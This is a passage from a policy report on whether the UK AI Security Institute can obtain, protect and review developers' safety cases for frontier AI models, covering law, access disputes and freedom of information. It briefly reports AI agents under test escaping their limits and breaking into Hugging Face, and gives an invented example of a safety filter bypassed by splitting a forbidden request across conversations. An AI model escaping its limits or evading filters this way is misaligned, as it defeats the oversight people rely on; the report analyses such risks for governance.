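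This approach could be useful even if debate fails, because Pfau expected other methods of supervising very capable models to run into many of the same problems. But a sketch can only direct research towards gaps that somebody has noticed. Goemans and colleagues thought that knowing whether an analysis is complete was perhaps the main challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

The Alignment Project followed later in 2025. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes it as a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and control. Its backers include governments, companies and philanthropists.

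Irving has since left the institute. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast in 2026, it introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. According to a summary by his interviewer, Tom Reed, Irving thinks that the leading companies' combined plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

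### What only a real safety case could tell a government

A government can learn from a sketch what a sound argument would need and where science can't yet supply it. That is enough to decide which research to fund and which questions to ask a company, but not to judge any particular model, because the model in a sketch is hypothetical.

A developer's real case would fill in the details. In the cyber template, these include where the company set its thresholds and why, how many rounds of testing it ran, and who has the authority to take the model offline. The invented example above depended on a testing log, which a company would have little reason to publish.

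The institute can learn some of this by testing models, but it can't learn from test scores which doubts the company's staff raised or what risk the company decided to accept. It may also have no access to a model that a company uses only internally, as in the debate sketch. There, the government would depend on the company to tell it how many actions the agent takes and whether the datacentre is reset between runs.

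Some open research questions probably need real safety cases too. In February 2025, Buhl and colleagues listed several, including how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence and how far test results generalise. Researchers can compare wordings using hypothetical models, but to find out whether test results generalise, they would have to compare what a developer predicted before release with what its model did afterwards.

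UK AISI wanted to see real examples. When it published the cyber template, it encouraged organisations to apply the template to real systems and invited developers who were considering this to get in touch, though it did not ask them to submit the results.

Developers could also learn from the exchange. Goemans and colleagues suggested that companies work with national cybersecurity authorities when choosing their risk models, because those authorities may know of attack methods that have never been made public.

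## Could the institute require a developer to hand over a safety case?

In 2024 no Act of Parliament gave the institute the power to demand a model, a safety case or any other document from a developer, and this was still true in December 2026. The institute relied on promises that companies had made around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and by the following spring journalists and MPs were asking whether the companies were keeping them. The government elected in July 2024 promised a law, but Parliament has not passed one. The business secretary now argues that a British law could cause the country to lose access to the most advanced models.

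### The institute's legal position in 2024

The institute was a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI Security Institute still describes itself that way on its website, although it has since moved to the Cabinet Office. A directorate is not legally separate from its department, so the institute could do only what ministers could do. Ministers can ask a company for a document or sign an agreement with it, but they need an Act of Parliament to force it to hand the document over. No Act dealt with the safety of frontier AI.

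In the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also said the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute might, however, support "a clear process for AI tech companies to disclose information" to bodies responsible for public safety, where regulators had no such process already. The department saw parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. But nuclear operators are legally required to disclose safety information, while the department made all of the institute's information-sharing channels voluntary.

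Other British regulators did have powers, and the government planned to rely on them. *Governance of AI*, a Commons committee report, describes a March 2023 white paper under which existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, to AI in their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand documents about how a company handles personal data. But a safety case about cyberattacks or loss of control would fall largely outside any one regulator's field, and none of these powers belonged to the institute.

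### The Bletchley promises and the dispute over access

A few days before the summit, the UK government said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that it had encouraged companies to publish details of their safety policies. At the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before and after release.

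Accounts differ on how much the companies promised. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the summit had agreed on safety as a "shared responsibility", with developers running their own tests and government providing external ones. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, described a firmer commitment. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* quotes him as saying that the summit produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". On either account, the promise was about models, and a company could have kept it by letting the institute test a model, without explaining in writing why it thought the model was safe.

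In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

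Greg Clark's committee took up the complaint in May, shortly after Sunak called a general election. It wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. Naming a developer was probably the strongest sanction available without new legislation. It might have embarrassed the company, but it would not have given the institute access to the model. Clark also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

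In the institute's own account that November, Ilott and Leung reported that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. This suggests that relations had improved since the spring, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the institute also tested models that were already public, and Ilott and Leung did not say how many of the 16 it had seen before release. They named no company that had refused.

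### Who decides what the evaluators see

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society, argued that voluntary access lets companies shape what is tested. Because a company can refuse access, it can also set conditions, such as offering one version of a model but not another, allowing a few days of testing instead of several weeks, or keeping evaluators away from the model's inner workings. The evaluators may then miss the main problem even if they report honestly on what they saw.

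Relying on voluntary sharing is a bigger problem for safety cases than for models, because the company writes the safety case as well as deciding whether to share it. It might send the institute its summary and leave out the testing logs. Companies are also more likely to share a strong safety case than one they know is weak, so a government that relies on volunteers will tend to read the better ones.

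Another weakness is that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk its evaluators have found but can't make it do so, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie was answering people who thought Britain did not need to regulate AI models because it already had the institute.

There is also a serious case against a legal duty. Parliament would probably have needed about a year just to pass an Act, and the institute evaluated 16 models in that much time. The Act would also have had to say what companies must submit, at a time when the institute's own researchers thought nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A legal duty drafted in 2024 might have fixed in place the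 inability arguments that more capable models were about to make obsolete.

A legal requirement could also make safety cases less candid. The most useful part of a safety case for an outside reader is often the list of reasons it might be wrong. A developer's staff may write that list frankly for researchers who want to improve the argument. If the same document could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers would want to read it first and might remove the doubts. This worry is plausible, but the voluntary system allows a developer to share nothing, which isn't candid either.

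A government could combine voluntary and compulsory sharing by holding a legal power in reserve. Companies would keep sharing material by agreement, knowing that ministers could demand it if they stopped. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a similar possibility. A dedicated regulator for frontier AI might have to wait for a later bill because safety standards and the science of AI risk were still at an early stage, but ministers might receive powers in the meantime. The think tank also wanted a clear timeline for any later bill, so that developers would know what to expect.

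### The law that was promised

The incoming Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It did not include an AI bill among those it meant to introduce.

That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year. Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. They expected this to give developers long-term clarity about how to work with the institute, and called it a critical step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed.

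A statutory footing would not automatically have given the institute a right to safety cases. An Act can establish a public body and protect its independence from ministers without giving it any power to compel others. To give the institute that power, the Act would have had to specify which companies must supply documents, when, and what the penalty would be for refusing. The government never published a draft with these details.

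The government had also promised to make the companies' own commitments compulsory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, which cites a statement by Kyle. ControlAI also says that the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for increasing the use of AI in Britain, repeated the promise to make the institute a statutory body. If Kyle meant the Seoul commitments, turning them into law unchanged might not have helped the institute much, since the "home government" of most leading developers is in Washington. A British Act would have had to name the institute as a recipient.

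ControlAI wanted to go further and make the institute an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. That would have ended the separation between research and regulation on which the institute was founded. It would also have tested the argument about candour, because the people reading a company's doubts could also have punished it.

The government did not introduce a bill in 2025. The Guardian reported in February of that year that ministers had delayed the legislation to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Members of the House of Lords were still asking for legislation a year later. In a debate on 4 June 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker wanted principles for AI put on a statutory footing and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's view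 that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the promised law had lapsed.

### The autumn of 2026

That report came during a new dispute over access, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI broke any British law. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported was the first time the company had done so. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that the company had declined to submit the model. Just over two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that both companies could withhold new models, and counted this as Anthropic's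 second refusal within a month.

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly before release, which a developer would have to show in a safety case.

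Narayan wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", in a letter that mentioned no particular law (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour Party conference shortly afterwards, he sounded less interested in legislating. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

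John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can expose a developer to a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The bigger problem with applying Narayan's argument to safety cases is that the models the institute most wants to understand come from American companies, which mostly train them abroad. Restrictions on training in Britain do not help British officials see the safety cases for models trained elsewhere.

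In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, given at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary," but added that the government would not look to law alone. He opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them, so Parliament created an inspectorate of four people. He drew the lesson that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The institute has the expertise, but it has no legal right of access comparable to the factory inspectors' right to enter a mill.

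The measures the government announced that day did not include such a right. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These included ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and the government planned to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry them out. A reporting duty might apply to a hospital that uses an AI system but not to the system's developer. Even if it covered developers, an incident report describes what has already gone wrong, whereas a company writes a safety case before a decision to explain why it expects things to go right.

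The Cabinet Office also promised support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a system was developed and tested. Narayan told the companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. A safety case is meant to establish whether a company can control those risks, and Narayan left the companies to judge that for themselves.

By then, according to the Cabinet Office, the institute was testing new models again "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The reference to the US Government suggests that access to American models no longer depended on the companies alone. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), that the institute had good relations with Anthropic and other developers. He said it was still testing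 the most capable models before companies deployed them, but did not say that it tested all of them. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri had still described the institute's way of working, which centres on such access, as having been under threat.

### The gaps that MPs found

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Narayan had written to in September, published its own assessment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee calls the institute's work invaluable but finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. In its view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

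The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. A law that filled only this gap would settle the 2024 dispute, but it would not require developers to hand over safety cases. Even if the institute could run its tests, a developer could still withhold its own safety argument, its testing logs and its staff's doubts.

The gap most relevant to safety cases is the absence of what the committee calls "safety-proof evidence before release". Parliament could fill it by requiring developers to show before release that a model is safe enough, and a safety case would be an obvious way to do so. The committee also identifies a lack of independent verification of safety claims. A law that required evidence but no outside check might leave officials with long documents that nobody had tested. Checkers would also need a written argument from the developer, or they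 would have to work out for themselves what it was claiming.

The usefulness of a safety case would depend on other items on the list. The UK has no agreed definition of acceptable risk, so each company would choose its own threshold and then argue that its model fell below it. The government also has no power to halt deployment, so a reader who found a fatal flaw could only point it out. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had raised a related concern in September, listing pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators among the problems with existing protections.

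*Guardrails for growth* recommends measures including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. A duty to prevent harm might encourage companies to write safety cases that they could later show a court, but it would not by itself entitle the institute to read them.

The government usually replies to a select committee within two months, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. Meanwhile, two senior ministers have publicly addressed many of the same issues.

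### Burnham's principles and Reynolds's objection

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, appeared before a committee of senior MPs and read out two passages from a letter he had received the day before from the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Both passages appear in the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and neither contains a request for new powers. In one, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. In the other, they said they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

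Burnham then set out four principles, two of which bear on safety cases. Under transparency, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Under independent verification, outside experts, who might work inside the companies, would check whether developers were managing the risks effectively. An expert working inside a company could see most of what goes into a safety case without the company submitting one. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", to continue during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

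Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain should not make independent testing before release a legal duty, because no single country could pass such a law on its own. His main worry was that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). According to The Guardian, officials also feared that a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American tools.

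Reynolds has a point about the balance of power. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledged, and a company might rather launch late in Britain than give British officials its most sensitive document. But Britain had no such law when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so the voluntary approach had not secured access either. The institute was evaluating new models again within about a month, which may show that good relations can restore access where a legal battle would have made things worse, or may equally show how much access depends on the US government.

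Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. An Act could make a safety case a condition of offering a model to British customers, wherever the developer is based. That would cover the main commercial products. It would do little about a model with published weights that anyone can download from abroad, and nothing about a model that a company uses only internally, as in the institute's debate sketch.

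### A committee asks for an unpublished report

While ministers argued about future powers, Byrne was using Parliament's existing powers to try to obtain a document from Anthropic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents, and the published report had passages blacked out. On 27 November Byrne asked for the missing text. The report was not a safety case, but the request raised the same problem because a British public body wanted unpublished evidence about risk from an American developer.

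Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head for the UK and Ireland said that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic had let METR see its internal documents but kept the full findings from Parliament. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that a voluntary system leaves this kind of choice to companies.

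Commons committees, unlike the institute, have a formal power to send for papers. They seldom take it as far as a confrontation, because the House has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially one by a company based abroad. In his answer the same day, Byrne asked again without invoking the power, this time for a copy on a confidential basis, and gave Anthropic until 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He wrote that commercial sensitivity might be a reason not to publish the passages, but that it did not prevent the company from showing them to a committee in confidence.

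## How would a safety case be kept confidential?

Byrne's offer to read METR's missing passages in confidence does not settle how much protection such a promise gives. A developer with a safety case to share would want to know who could read it, how the institute would store it, and whether anyone could obtain it under freedom of information law. British law protects most of what a company would worry about, but it gives less protection to what the institute's reviewers write. It is hard to say whether the institute promises more than the law requires, because the terms on which it receives unreleased models and documents do not appear to be public.

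### What is sensitive, and to whom

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI expected safety cases to contain "proprietary and sensitive information". The main danger varies between parts of the document. A rival would want the account of how the company trained the model. In Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer describes its training data, its methods and how much computing power it used. A real developer might add details that competitors could copy.

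Attackers would be more interested in the safeguards. Knowing what an AI misuse monitor looks for and how often it misses would help them much more than knowing that it exists. Results from dangerous-capability tests vary more in how sensitive they are. A score reveals little, but the transcript of a successful test might serve as instructions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by the AI Security Institute, says that evaluators handle information on how to misuse AI systems, draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards. Their work can also produce a more dangerous system than the one the company gave them.

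Unresolved weaknesses are probably the most sensitive part of a safety case. Attackers could exploit them until the company fixes them, and customers or people suing the company might be interested in them for much longer.

The institute also keeps the details of its testing methods from developers, because someone who knew them could manipulate the results (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It has also suggested that companies guarantee not to log its tests. If the institute replied frankly to a safety case, it could reveal the same secrets, for instance by asking about an attack that only government specialists know of.

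### Agreements and secure storage

Buhl and colleagues had in mind a secure platform for receiving safety cases and memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of what each side intends to do, usually without legal force. A memorandum could specify who may read a safety case, when it will be deleted and what the institute may publish.

The British government has published its memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are general agreements on cooperation. Narayan pointed MPs to them in March 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One result he mentioned was an AI assistant that Anthropic was developing for the government's website. The American institute also has memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presents as a basis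 for joint research and testing. Outsiders learn from an announcement like that that an agreement exists, but not who may read what a company hands over.

More is public about how the institute protects information after receiving it. According to the October 2024 post, it divides its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group has a list of named members, who see only what they need for their work. Staff use separate code names for each main AI company and each round of pre-release testing, so that colleagues outside the testing team can't easily tell which model is involved. The institute also hires people to test its systems for weaknesses by attacking them.

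These rules suit model tests better than safety cases. A cyber specialist can test a model's hacking skills without seeing the biology results. But the claims in a safety case depend on each other, so at least one reviewer has to read the whole document, including the parts the company would most like to restrict.

### One claim, three readers

A company that shares redacted versions, as Buhl and colleagues suggested, has to decide what each reader should see. Suppose it claims that its filter reliably stops users from getting help with attacks on power stations. Its testers tried ten ways of getting past the filter, 200 times each. Nine of these methods worked a total of 6 times in 1,800 attempts. The tenth, splitting a forbidden request across several conversations, worked 40 times in 200. The company expects to fix this in six weeks.

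| | The institute | An outside researcher | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Every prompt and reply | Success rates for ten attacks, labelled A to J | 46 of 2,000 attempts got through, or 2.3 per cent |
| Open weakness | How the split-request attack works, and the plan for fixing it | Attack J works 20 per cent of the time | The company is still improving the filter |
| Possible checks | Repeat the attack on the model | Question the sample sizes and the choice of average | Compare the claim with later incidents |

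Each version is accurate, but the public one is misleading. The 2.3 per cent is an average over ten attacks, and a real attacker who finds the one that works will use only that one. The researcher can see this without learning how to carry out the attack. The company could also include the 20 per cent figure in the public version, perhaps after the fix, which would tell attackers little more than that a weakness had existed.

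Someone who has read the full document is best placed to notice such a problem, so an agreement could let the institute comment on the redactions before the company publishes. The company would still decide what to take out.

### The institute as a trusted intermediary

Suppose a second company has the same weakness and doesn't know it. The first company has little reason to warn a rival, and its lawyers may worry about competition law if the two exchange any information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had this sort of problem in mind when it suggested in 2023 that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". After reading the first company's safety case, the institute could warn every developer about split requests without naming the source.

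The department did not work out the details. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so rivals might guess which one a warning came from. The institute would also need the developer's permission, or a clause in the agreement, to pass on warnings based on a document shared in confidence. Some information could raise competition problems even if it passed through the government. A warning about an attack is probably harmless, but news of a rival's release date could help companies coordinate their plans.

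### Freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a British public authority for information it holds. The authority has to answer within 20 working days and hand the information over unless an exemption applies. The institute is part of a government department, so the Act covers it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the Act and publishes guidance on the exemptions.

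Section 41, which covers information given in confidence, would protect a developer best. The official notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* describe it as an absolute exemption, so officials do not apply the Act's usual public interest test. According to the ICO's *How do you apply section 41?*, the exemption applies only if the authority obtained the information from someone else and would probably lose a lawsuit for breach of confidence if it released it. The information must not be trivial or publicly available, and the company must have supplied it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence. For commercial information, the authority must also show that release would harm the company. Most of an unpublished safety case would probably qualify.

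Marking a safety case "confidential" would not be enough to protect it. The Home Office tried to use section 41 to withhold a report that its drug advisers had marked confidential, but a tribunal rejected the argument in 2023. The advisers normally worked in the open, and nobody had explained the marking. A developer would be safer with a written agreement that sets out which parts of the safety case are confidential and why.

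Section 41 would usually not cover the agreement itself, because the exemption applies only to information obtained from someone else, and tribunals treat agreed terms as the work of both sides. Derry City Council, for example, could not use it to withhold a fax from Ryanair marked "private and confidential", because the two had done business on the terms in the fax. A request for the agreement, which would show how the institute promises to treat companies' documents, might therefore have a better chance than a request for the documents, though the institute could try other exemptions.

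The reviewers' own conclusions are open to disclosure for a similar reason. When NHS England tried to withhold a report based on data from hospital trusts, the Information Commissioner decided that section 41 covered the data but not the conclusion, which NHS England had written itself. The exemption can also cover a reviewer's comments if they would reveal the company's information. In the invented example, it would probably cover a note on how to split a request, but it might not cover a general finding that the company had tested its filter too little.

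The public interest can also override a duty of confidence. The ICO gives the example of a police force that publicly praises the accuracy of a new breathalyser when confidential documents from the supplier cast doubt on it. Releasing the documents could be justified because it would correct a false impression on a matter of public concern. If the government had publicly praised the company's filter, a requester could make the same argument for releasing the 20 per cent figure. But the authority also has to consider whether it could release less, such as the figure without a description of the attack.

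If section 41 does not apply, the institute could turn to section 43, which covers trade secrets and commercial interests. Officials do not have to prove that releasing a trade secret would do harm. For other commercial information, the ICO expects them to show how release would cause harm, and normally to ask the company for its views instead of guessing. In both cases, they must then weigh the public interest. The information may become less sensitive over time, as bids often do once a contract has been awarded. Details of a safeguard might matter less after the company retires the model, while a training method could stay valuable for years.

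The institute's former department has already used this exemption successfully. It withheld some details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, and in December 2025 the ICO (2025) upheld the refusal on the grounds of commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs.

Descriptions of weak safeguards could also fall under section 24, on national security. The ICO asks whether withholding the information is "reasonably necessary", not just whether the information relates to national security. It accepts that harmless-looking details can become dangerous when someone combines them with others. A minister can sign a certificate that settles whether the exemption applies, but officials must still weigh the public interest.

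One case under section 24 resembles the position of a British institute that reads American documents. Peter Burt asked the Ministry of Defence for a report on British officials' visit to a uranium facility in the United States. In 2011 a tribunal found that releasing it could undermine national security, partly because the details might help someone build a nuclear weapon. In the ICO's reading, the risk that the United States would stop cooperating and leave Britain less safe counted, but damage to American security would not count in itself. Officials could make the same argument about an American developer's safety case if they could show that British security depended on seeing such documents.

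The ICO's *The public interest test* reports a Supreme Court judgment of July 2025 that lets authorities weigh the public interest under several exemptions together, both for and against disclosure. Several exemptions may therefore justify withholding a safety case even if none would be enough alone. Section 41 is not included in this weighing because it is an absolute exemption.

### Who else could read it

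Under its 2023 founding document, the institute was expected to pass information to other parts of government and share its results with countries where companies would deploy the models. This concerned the institute's own findings, so a company's safety case might not be shared as freely. Still, a reviewer might want a biological weapons specialist in another department to read one chapter. That department would owe the company the same duty of confidence, according to the ICO's *What if you are a government department?*. Each new reader would still add to the risk of a leak. A developer might want the agreement to specify whether Cabinet Office ministers and their advisers may read the document.

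A safety case might also be passed to allied institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists sharing research insights, access to models and staff exchanges, as well as the joint tests. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on frontier AI capabilities, according to the government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. None of this requires an ally to see a company's safety case, and a developer could ask the British institute to seek permission before passing one on.

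Once a document is abroad, foreign disclosure law applies to it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) responded to a request for papers about Anthropic by blanking out whole pages under section 45 of the Australian act, which protects material obtained in confidence. The same release included text from a ministerial brief marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive", written for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Australian officials made those decisions under Australian law, so a promise of confidentiality from the UK government would not have bound them.

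### Secrecy and public scrutiny

If only the developer and the institute read the full safety case, nobody else can check whether the argument is sound or whether the institute reviewed it properly. Buhl and colleagues listed this as a drawback of safety cases compared with fixed public rules. They also warned that reviewing a safety case takes a lot of judgment, which leaves room for undue favours. They were writing about regulators, but an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has at least as much reason to be lenient.

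Outsiders often don't know which models the institute has seen. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether it had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the government can evidently name a tested model when it wants to. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that when reporters asked about Anthropic's decision in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

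Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date in the conference recess, when committee members were unavailable.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that full publication, like the threat of legal penalties, would make safety cases less detailed, because companies would leave out anything that rivals, attackers or critics could use. The ICO accepts that people share less with public bodies that break confidences, but the evidence comes from other fields, such as complaints about hospitals and bids for catering contracts. The prediction is reasonable for frontier AI, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

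One compromise would be to publish a safety case's main claims, its worst test results and the reviewers' conclusions, while keeping the prompts, training details and internal notes private. One of the hospital cases had a similar outcome. After an investigation into a mental health unit in north Wales, the Information Commissioner ordered the health board to release the investigator's report with some personal details removed. In 2022 a tribunal let the board withhold the full transcripts of its interviews with staff. The report already quoted the staff at length without naming them, and they might not have spoken so candidly if they had expected publication.

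The argument about thinner documents is a convincing reason to keep testing logs and lists of doubts confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide that a review took place, how long it lasted or what method the reviewers used. Whether to publish the reviewers' conclusions is the hardest question, because a company criticised in public may decline to share its next safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggested that reviewers could publish guidance on how they work, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. An independent auditor could read everything and report only on whether the institute had done its job. This would expose companies less than publishing the conclusions, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

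## How does reviewing a safety case differ from approving a model?

A reviewer tells a developer what is wrong with its safety case, while an approver decides whether the developer may release the model. Both may examine the safety case in the same way, but only an approver can stop a release. The institute has always described its work as advisory, and no British body has the power to approve or refuse a frontier AI model.

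### What the institute says about its own tests

In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The AI Safety Institute repeated these points in February 2024 and added that it gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It described its role as "a secondary check", which leaves the main check to the developer. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute's tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

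These statements are all about tests of models, but the reasons for them also apply to safety cases. The institute can't stop a release even if it has read the safety case, so it can't sensibly take responsibility for one. The science is also immature. In 2024 the institute considered that there were virtually no established standards for testing advanced AI, and it did not present its own tests as a comprehensive assessment of a system's safety. Standards for judging a whole safety argument are, if anything, less settled.

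A safety case makes the disclaimer more necessary. A test result is narrow, so the institute can report that a model solved 18 of 50 hacking tasks, for example, without taking a view on whether the model is safe. But the top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough. If the institute accepted every step of the argument, it would also be accepting that claim, and the company could fairly call this an endorsement. To stay within its own limits, the institute would have to comment on individual parts, for example by pointing out that a test does not support a particular claim, and give no verdict on the whole. It would also have to avoid ruling on how much risk is acceptable, which is a political judgment that ministers have not made.

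The findings can still be useful to government despite the disclaimers. Ilott and Leung wanted evaluations to give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The institute supplies that evidence, but any intervention has to come from somebody else.

### Who writes, who reads and who decides

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI point out that one body sometimes both reviews a safety case and decides what to do about it. A regulator that approves safety cases does both. Governments can also require developers to submit safety cases without taking over the decision.

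| | Voluntary sharing | Compulsory submission | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The developer, if it chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Who reads | Evaluators the developer agrees to, such as the institute | A body named in law | The regulator |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | The regulator |
| What follows a bad review | Advice | Advice, and a record that officials can use later | No release until the developer satisfies the regulator |

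Buhl and colleagues describe compulsory submission as a duty to send in safety cases "without regulators having any formal powers to penalize or restrict deployment". They suggest it as an interim measure that would give officials practice in reading safety cases. The government would add enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risk. Such a law would presumably still need a penalty for failing to submit, or the duty would be voluntary in practice.

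Nuclear power is the standard example of approval. The regulator (in Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation) must approve a safety case before it licenses a company to build or operate a facility. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators in licensed industries like this one commonly give guidance and comment on early drafts. An approval system therefore includes a good deal of ordinary review, and by the time of the formal decision the two sides should have dealt with most of the flaws the regulator can find.

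A regulator also typically sets the standard that the safety case has to meet. Many industries divide risks into three bands. A company may not run risks in the top band, must take every reasonable precaution against those in the middle band, and need do nothing more about those in the lowest. A voluntary reviewer can tell a developer that its threshold for acceptable risk is too lax, but the developer still decides what the threshold is.

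### One flaw under each arrangement

Suppose a developer plans to release a model worldwide in ten days. Its safety case depends on the claim that the model refuses to help with biological weapons. In tests, the model refused 990 of 1,000 such requests, all in English. It would refuse only about three in four in other languages, but nobody at the company has checked. Four more weeks of training would fix the problem. A reviewer reads the description of the tests and notices that they covered only English, although the release is worldwide.

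Under voluntary sharing, the developer might never have sent the document. If it did, the institute can point out the gap, offer to run the tests in other languages and advise a delay. The developer might agree, or block biology questions in other languages for a month, or launch on schedule. The institute can warn ministers, who can put pressure on the developer but can't stop the launch. It probably can't warn the public, because it read the document in confidence.

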